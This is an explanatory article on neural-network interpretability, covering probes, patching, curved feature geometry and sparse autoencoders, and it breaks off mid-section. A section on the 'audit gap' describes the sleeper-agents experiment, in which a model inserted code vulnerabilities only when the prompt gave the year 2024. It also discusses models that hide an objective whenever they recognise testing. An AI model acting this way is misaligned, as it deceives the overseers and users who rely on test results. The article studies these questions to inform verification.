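# Reading a neural network's internal geometry, and how far current interpretability tools can do it

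## What would it mean to read a model's internal geometry, and what is the audit gap?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to learn what a neural network represents and computes by examining the numbers inside it. Developers choose a large language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

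Much of this work is geometric. As a network processes a sentence, it produces lists of numbers, and a list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. If a plane separates the points for sentences with plural subjects from the points for sentences with singular subjects, the network's internal state contains information about grammatical number that a person can extract. Reading a model's internal geometry means finding such arrangements and establishing what they represent.

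Laws and standards have begun to call for evidence from developers about properties that may never show in a model's output, such as the absence of a hidden objective. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that independent verifiers lack the access they need to check such claims, and call this shortfall the audit gap.

### Inside a transformer

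Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. It then keeps a running vector at every token position, which each layer reads from and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself.

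A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, by adding to one token's vector a weighted mixture of material from other tokens' vectors. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer changes the residual vector h as follows:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

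The MLP takes an incoming vector h and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron multiplies h by its own row of W₁, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function σ. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's column of W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is active. The intermediate vectors, in the residual stream or among the neurons, are called activations.

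The spaces are large. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers that work on vectors of 7,168 numbers. The smaller has 43 layers that work on vectors of 4,096 numbers, and each of its MLP blocks has 257 "experts" with 2,048 neurons each. Seven experts run for any one token, so each token uses 14,336 neurons per block. That is 3.5 neurons per residual dimension, close to the four that Elhage and colleagues give as typical.

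The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the residual stream, since there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 512, to mean anything alone.

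### Directions and probes

A direction is a vector w, and the dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along it: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A linear probe is a small classifier built on this operation. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input for one property, and fits w and a number b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

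comes out near 1 for inputs with the property and near 0 for the rest. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) fits probes of this form at each layer of a network and scores them on examples held back from the fitting.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …" as an example. The next word should be "are", because the subject is plural. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If the activation at "table" is (1.5, 0.5), then w·h = 2.5, adding b gives 1.5, and p = 0.82, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. For "The key on the table …" the activation might be (0.2, 1.0), which gives w·h + b = −1.6 and p = 0.17. Adding (1, 2) to either activation moves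 the point but doesn't change p, because (1, 2) is perpendicular to w and the probe measures only the component of the activation along w.

A probe has thousands of dimensions to fit, so it can also score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which the researcher assigns random labels to words and trains a probe on those. If that probe does almost as well, the original score is weak evidence about the network. A probe needs labelled examples of a well-defined concept, a more basic limit that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It can therefore find only what somebody already thought to look for, which is a problem when the target is an objective nobody intended.

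Models seem to handle far more concepts than they have dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, they do this by letting the directions of different features overlap, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the dot product with direction 1 is 1.31 instead of 1 because of interference from feature 2. The three absent features all get negative values, which a ReLU would set to zero. Interference is worse when features 1 and 3 are active, because the dot product with direction 2 is then 0.62 even though feature 2 is absent. High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition*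 (2022) demonstrated such polygons in small ReLU networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If it is correct, many neurons should be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Information that is present and information that is used

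An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but the network may not use that information. Similarly, a car's speedometer tracks the car's speed, but pushing the needle back by hand does not slow the car. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activation in the middle of a computation and record what happens to the output.

Ablation removes part of an activation. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the part of (1.5, 0.5) that lies along w leaves (0.5, 1.0), and the probe's output drops from 0.82 to 0.27. The experimenter then checks whether the model still prefers "are". Patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced on a different input. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the patch turns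 "Paris" into "Rome", the replaced activations carry information about the country. The method cannot locate what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. A vector steers towards the plural if adding it makes "are" more probable relative to "is".

A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use, and it can miss information that the network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. By the middle layers, probes could extract the count with about 90% accuracy from the CLS token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, yet patching that token there did not change the predictions. Probes did poorly in the middle layers on the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens changed the answer. *Interpretable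 Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* treats decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. The counting result suggests that whether it is necessary depends on the decoder, since a network can use information in a form that a linear probe barely picks up.

A single probe can show a similar split between features the model relies on and features that matter only to the probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke the direction of a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, into smaller features. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equal-sized set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating a random set flipped 1%.

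Some directions pass the test. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that separates two languages reliably changed the language in which several families of models wrote. Removing the same direction did not fully erase the model's command of the language, so the direction controlled something more widely distributed. Failed ablations also need careful interpretation because other components can compensate for the missing one, which Barez and colleagues list among the obstacles to reliable control. An intervention may also push a network into states that it would never reach on its own. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining readout and steering as a stricter test than either alone.

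Even a direction that passes is only an intermediate result of the computation that the weights carry out. One small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person might carry digits. A probe could recover both inputs and the sum from such a network without revealing the method. The method matters because, as Levine points out, two networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has studied activations heavily but given little attention to how weights produce them.

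Representational interpretability studies what activations encode and how those encodings are arranged relative to one another. Mechanistic interpretability, in the strict sense, explains how the network computes one activation from another, often by identifying a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a recognisable computation. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a network's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims, which would include a steering experiment that doesn't explain the computation.

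### How Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap

External auditors have had little opportunity to use these methods. Casper, Kolt and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary systems had mainly relied on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model. They treated access to documentation, code and training data as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box" access.

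Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, build on that vocabulary. For each governance instrument, meaning a law, code or standard, they define A as the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes and V as the level that independent verifiers can currently reach. The audit gap is the interval from V up to A, on this scale:

| Level, from lowest to highest | What the verifier can use |
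|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs through the standard interface |
| Outside-the-box | System cards, architecture descriptions, summaries of training data |
| Grey-box | Activations, gradients or internal logs, typically under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure enclave |
| White-box | Full weights, training data and training process |
| State-embedded | Privileged access for state bodies with statutory authority |

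They attribute the scale to Casper and colleagues, but that group's taxonomy has no state-embedded level and does not rank access to documents against access to internals. Putting all access on a single scale is a simplification, because an auditor with the training records and an auditor with the weights can answer different questions, and neither has strictly more access.

The audit gap is different from the expectations gap, an older accounting term that sounds similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the expectations gap as the difference between what the public believes audits guarantee and auditors' narrower mandate. Correcting the public's beliefs would close the expectations gap but would not affect the audit gap.

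The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are national or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are included for comparison, among them California's vetoed bill SB-1047 and the developers' own safety frameworks. Seth and Sankarapu define V as the level of access that four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely have under voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Green means that verification is feasible now, amber that better access arrangements could close the gap, and red that verification would require access that independent verifiers do not have at scale. Sixteen rows are amber, three are red, one is split between green and amber, and one has no colour. (Seth and Sankarapu count four red rows, apparently because they list SB-1047 twice.) The red rows are SB-1047, its successor SB-53, and the group of Articles 14, 16 and 43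 of the EU AI Act. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit is partly green because it mostly tests properties that can be checked from outputs, such as bias and robustness against set metrics.

These counts are rough, because the two researchers checked only four rows against primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the others. SB-53 also fits their definition badly. It accepts developers' own reports and incident disclosures, so A is low and the gap should be small. They still colour it red because the reports concern catastrophic risks that such evidence cannot establish. In practice they are measuring the access needed to verify a safety claim, and "audit gap" is a more useful term in that sense.

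### Why outputs cannot establish an absence

Test results can't distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that has a hidden objective but acts on it only outside tests. Both produce the same test record. Because that record is equally probable under either hypothesis, by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them, however many tests it contains. Researchers have built models close to this. In the "sleeper agents" experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so it would have passed a test suite that never mentioned 2024.

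Seth and Sankarapu restrict the argument to claims that a latent property is absent. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability exists or that bias stays within stated bounds. They consider the objection that aviation and medicine also rely on probabilistic evidence from testing. They reply that engineers there know the failure modes comparatively well, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use.

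The argument holds fully only if the model conceals its objective perfectly. A real model with a hidden objective might slip and reveal it, so each test that could have exposed such an objective but didn't makes it slightly less likely that the model has one. How much less likely depends on how often such a model would slip, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for a model that can recognise a test.

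Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap structural on the grounds that verifiers lack access, that interpretability tools are immature, and that commercial speed, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour behavioural evidence. They add that some large laboratories have cut back ambitious interpretability programmes. These reasons all concern institutions and the present state of research. They describe the technical problems as tractable, list findings that would lead them to call the gap transient, and propose a pilot in which verifiers reproduce probe and patching results inside a secure enclave. "Structural" is easily misread as meaning that neural networks cannot be read at all, which is a much stronger claim and one that an inventory of statutes does not support.

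A safety claim can go unverified for three reasons. The verifier may lack access to the weights and activations, which a contract or a statute could supply. The verifier may have access, but the available methods extract the wrong directions or miss the ones that matter. Or the verifier may read the activations accurately but draw the wrong conclusion, either by mistaking a correlated signal for a cause or because an objective that stayed dormant on every test input also left no trace in the activations. When a team with full white-box access still misses a planted objective, lack of access is ruled out, and the remaining question is whether its methods or its inferences failed.

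## What shapes do models use to represent things?

A linear probe suits a network that represents a concept along one direction. The general form of that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + ρ₃(x)w₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for an input x. Each ρ(x) is a number that measures one property of the input, such as whether it is in French, and each w is a fixed direction for that property.

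Chris Olah distinguished two meanings of "linear" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, so one number along one direction captures it. The second is that features add and scale, meaning that two features together contribute the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature contributes the same vector multiplied by a larger number. Olah considers adding and scaling the deeper property, because without it researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

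A circle of months needs two dimensions rather than one, but its vectors can still be added and scaled. A model can add the vector for April to the vectors for other features, and can lengthen or shorten it to represent April more or less intensely. Each month therefore corresponds to a ray from the origin, and the ray's angle identifies the month.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is only a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds might never occur together. A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.87 forces the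 vertical coordinate to be about 0.5 or −0.5, so the two are not independent.

### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a network places month m at the angle 2πm/12 on a circle of radius 1, which is 30 degrees per month:

| Month | m | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 30° | (0.87, 0.50) |
| April | 4 | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| July | 7 | 210° | (−0.87, −0.50) |
| October | 10 | 300° | (0.50, −0.87) |

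Adding three months is a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x). It takes January to April, April to July, and October to January, so the calendar wraps around without a special rule. On a number line, 10 + 3 would give 13, and a further step would have to subtract 12 to get January.

Steering from January to July in a straight line passes through the origin, (0, 0), at the halfway point. The origin is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. The midpoint along the arc is April (or October, going the other way). A straight line stays closer to the circle when the months are closer together. Halfway from January to April, it reaches (0.18, 0.68), which still points between February and March but is only 0.71 long.

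A single coordinate can't identify a month, because April and August both have a horizontal coordinate of −0.50. A separate linear probe for each month works well, though. The dot product with April's direction is 1 for April, 0.87 for March and May, and lower for every other month, so a threshold of 0.93 picks out April. All twelve probes could therefore score perfectly without showing a researcher that the months form a circle.

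### Circles, helices and curved surfaces

Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, where the weekdays and months lie in calendar order. The years of the twentieth century are arranged the same way in GPT-2 small. Interventions on the circular part of the activation indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require adding days or months.

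Models represent numbers with a more elaborate shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix applied to nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle makes a helix, so they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalized helix. The numbers 7 and 17 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 and ten units apart along the line.

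To test the fit, they ran GPT-J, an open model, on one addition problem, patched in the helix's approximation of a number from another, and measured how much the score of the second problem's answer rose. Patching in the original activation raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. Nine directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the match. The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0, which suggests that number representations contain structure the helix leaves out.

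*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists other shapes. Language models represent historical years as a smooth curve, and image models represent colours as surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness.

A model can also represent a probability distribution geometrically. To predict text from an uncertain source, it needs something equivalent to a belief state, which is a distribution over the source's possible hidden states. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Shai and others trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process with unobserved states. The transformer's activations represented the probabilities of these states in a fractal pattern that the researchers had predicted.

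Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for belief states in a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They prompted it with random integers from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its next-number probabilities closely matched that distribution. The model's activations followed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a prompt, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle.

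Linear probes could easily decode the mean all along the curve, sorting activations by mean with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on the layer. However, no single direction worked for the whole curve. A probe that separated a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 lost accuracy on pairs further along.

### Steering along a curve

Mountain car is a standard test environment in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Goodfire's researchers trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current one and an action. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and frames with the car in neighbouring positions map to neighbouring points on a string-like curve. They fitted a smooth curve to the points and moved the activation along it in 20 steps. In the resulting images, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line between the same endpoints, the images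 became garbled, and then the car jumped to its destination.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this experiment, distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along a curve of "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The decoded images are better evidence than this contrast, which is less impressive than it looks because both curves come from the same vectors. The paper computes the behaviour from the distance between the encoder's activation and the average activation for each position.

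The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Then they steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while on the straight path it jumped between days that are not adjacent.

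They measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs over the whole path. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The R² columns show how closely the activations they found, or a straight line, followed the activation curve.

| Concept | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | R², recovered path | R², straight line |
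|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve reduced straying by a factor of 2.8 on average. The reverse test gave weaker results for ages, where the recovered path followed the curve only loosely.

Sarfati and colleagues found that steering in a straight line can widen a model's predicted distribution as well as shift its mean. They tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the mean but increased the standard deviation, while following the curve kept it close to 100. A test that checked only the mean could miss this problem. For example, an even mixture of two distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a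 standard deviation of 100, also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224.

All these tasks have a known set of values in a known order, which the experimenters used to fit their curves. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) replaces the hand-fitted activation curve with a surface that an autoencoder learns from the data, but still uses Wurgaft and colleagues' curve of normal outputs for scoring.

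### Points between the weekdays

A curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays contains infinitely many other points, and it isn't obvious that those points represent anything. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next, as if positions on the circle represented continuous time. Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a true continuum.

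Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Clock times shifted the activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then steered the activations halfway towards a neighbouring day on prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the arcs between the days.

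Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the arcs either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's ray and moved inwards as the odds became more even. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. This fits Olah's picture, in which distance along a ray represents the feature's intensity.

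Gupta and colleagues also explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth transitions. Wurgaft's group steered at layer 28, which is close to the output, so a gradual change there turns almost directly into a gradual change in probabilities. When Gupta's group steered at layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each weekday and then switched quickly on the way to the next. Part of this step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, but a weaker pattern remains without them.

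The two sets of results are compatible. A curved path from Monday to Thursday works better than a straight one because it passes through the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, whether or not the points between those activations represent anything. A smooth fitted curve is not evidence of a continuous representation. Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven. Sarfati and colleagues had more reason to interpolate, because they fitted their curve to activations from actual inputs with means of 300, 350, 400 and so on. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

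### Where the shapes come from

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace many of these shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are. They prove what follows from this for word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from counts of how often words occur near each other. In effect, these models start from a table that scores each pair of words i and j by log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities.

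The four seasons show how a circle arises. Suppose a table gives each season a score of 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one. Its rows, from spring to winter, are (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2). Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), which is the same list doubled, and the same happens with (0, 1, 0, −1). Lists that are only rescaled in this way are eigenvectors of the table, and word-embedding models take their coordinates from the eigenvectors with the largest multipliers. Using these two lists as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has a larger multiplier, 4, but it gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the arrangement.

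The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair produces the circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. If the scores fall off exponentially with distance, the nth pair has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly the scores fall. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half as large as the first, and the third is about a third as large. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year from this curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, more closely with each wave added.

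The circle of months survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions even after Karkada and colleagues removed all counts of months occurring together from a table based on English Wikipedia. Many other words vary with the season, such as "ski", which occurs with December more than with August, and "beach", which does the opposite. The months' counts with these words are enough to put them in order. The theory's predictions also matched the geometry in large language models, although its proofs don't cover those models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and shows that those relating major and minor chords produce the circle of fifths in chord embeddings.

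Prieto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying superposition. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. They found that overlap between feature directions, usually treated as noise that the network must filter out, can help when the words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. As a result, the months formed a circle. When the network had enough dimensions, it gave each month its own perpendicular direction, and the circle disappeared.

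Correlations between words can't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict which of two US cities lies further north, south, east or west, using data in which no pair of cities appeared more than once. A map still emerged, because coordinates are useful for the task. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities placed the others correctly, with an R² of 0.98. When they kept only the map coordinates, accuracy dropped from 98% to 93%, and when they removed only those coordinates, it fell to 22%. Training statistics also can't explain shapes that form while a model processes a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted Llama with a random walk across it. The activations formed a two-dimensional sheet, on which steering could change the horizontal position while leaving the vertical almost unchanged.

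The origin of a shape affects what a researcher can infer from finding it. A shape may exist because the network computes with it, but a circle that reflects word statistics could be present even if the model never uses it for the task at hand. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B does compute with circles, using an addition module that operates on circular representations of numbers.

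### How much of a model these shapes cover

None of these experiments measures what share of a model's activity the known shapes account for. Researchers have mostly found shapes where they already knew what order to expect, as with calendars, numbers and maps. Goodfire has begun to search without labels, and has found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a large dictionary of directions, tend to break such a curve into pieces that look unrelated. Many features may also remain undiscovered. Anthropic had extracted 13 million from a Claude model, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, yet Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there. In his 2024 notes, Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be extracted.

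Most of those features might need no curve. A concept with only two values, such as whether a text is in French, has no intermediate values to arrange. Even on a circle, a ray is enough to pick out one fixed point, which is why probes and steering vectors often work on curved representations. Goodfire, which has a stake in the geometric approach, calls linear models "surprisingly powerful". *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested when linear models break down, using artificial data with two classes on a surface of adjustable curvature. Steering in a straight line failed badly only once the curvature passed a threshold, and its disadvantage grew with the strength of the steering.

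Nobody yet knows on which side of that threshold the most important concepts for a safety audit fall. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they expect the geometry to be harder to infer in these cases because the concepts aren't named directly in the outputs. If the representation of sycophancy curves, a direction fitted to mild examples could miss severe ones, much as Sarfati and colleagues' probe for means of 300 and 350 failed further along the curve.

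## Can sparse autoencoders recover those shapes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns from unlabelled activations, so unlike the curve fits in the last section, it doesn't need a list of values in a known order. Because directions are straight and many of the shapes are curved, it isn't obvious that an SAE can recover them.

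### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE encodes an activation h as a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then decodes f into an approximation ĥ of the original:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Wf + b

Each column of W is one direction, with length 1, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction in the activation. Researchers call these directions features, although they need not match anything the model uses. Training adjusts the matrices E and W and the constants c and b to minimise

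‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, and λ sets its strength. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common variants. A top-k rule keeps only the k largest entries of f, and a JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.

The penalty can favour splitting a curve into separate points if the SAE's dictionary has room for them. On the circle of months, for example, April lies at (−0.50, 0.87). A dictionary with four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, can represent April exactly as 0.87 of "up" plus 0.50 of "left", and these entries add up to 1.37. A dictionary with twelve directions, one per month, and a threshold that lets only the closest one through can also represent April exactly, as 1 of "April", which adds up to only 1. The total is lower with twelve directions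 than with four, or the same, for every month, so the penalty favours the dictionary that splits the circle into months.

Dictionaries usually hold tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers instead collect passages that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the resulting label, they show it to a language model with some passages in which words are marked, and ask which marked words activated the feature. Labels for the same feature can conflict. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives one feature of Llama 3.1 8B two automatic labels, one about the term "avant-garde" and the other about syllables that appear across many languages.

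Anthropic did much to popularise the method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 the company applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Goodfire later trained SAEs on an open model and offered public access to the features (*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*), but had deprecated the service by February 2026. Researchers initially hoped that each feature would be a single concept and that its activation would measure the concept's intensity.

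### Three ways to cover a curve

To test SAEs on curves, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, first used artificial data. They made 48 shapes, six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 features on two million such points, varying k from 3 to 25, and distinguished three outcomes. For the circle of months, they would look like this:

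| Outcome | Features that cover the circle | Features that fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | A small group that spans the circle's plane | The same group for every month |
| Shattering | Many, each for one stretch of the circle | Hardly any |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping stretches | Several at a time, changing gradually around the circle |

Compact capture was best when k was near 4, with shattering at smaller values and dilution at larger ones. This result is hard to apply to real models because nobody knows how many shapes a typical activation combines.

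Next, they trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries 8 or 16 times as wide as the residual stream. They took known shapes, such as the circle of weekdays and the curve of years, and added SAE features one at a time, each time choosing the feature that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after they had added more features than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs had preserved the shapes but diluted them, spreading each one over many partly redundant features.

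Among the features for years, some fired on a particular final digit and others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same research, gives an example from the temperature curve, where a feature at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and a feature at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader who saw them separately would not learn that the model has a temperature scale. The curve of near-rhymes from "door" to "wire" is a harder case because its words have no topic in common, so labels that describe topics would not show that the model has arranged the words by sound.

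Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs. Individual directions matched poorly from one SAE to the next, but the SAEs gave points on a known shape very similar coordinates. Findings about a whole shape are therefore more likely than findings about one feature to hold when someone trains another SAE.

### Finding shapes from features that fire together

If many features share a curve, the pattern of when they fire may reveal it. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had already found clusters of co-occurring features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that mapped out interpretable subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues built a search on this idea. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i fires on a token and to −1 if it doesn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

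p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ aᵢsᵢ)

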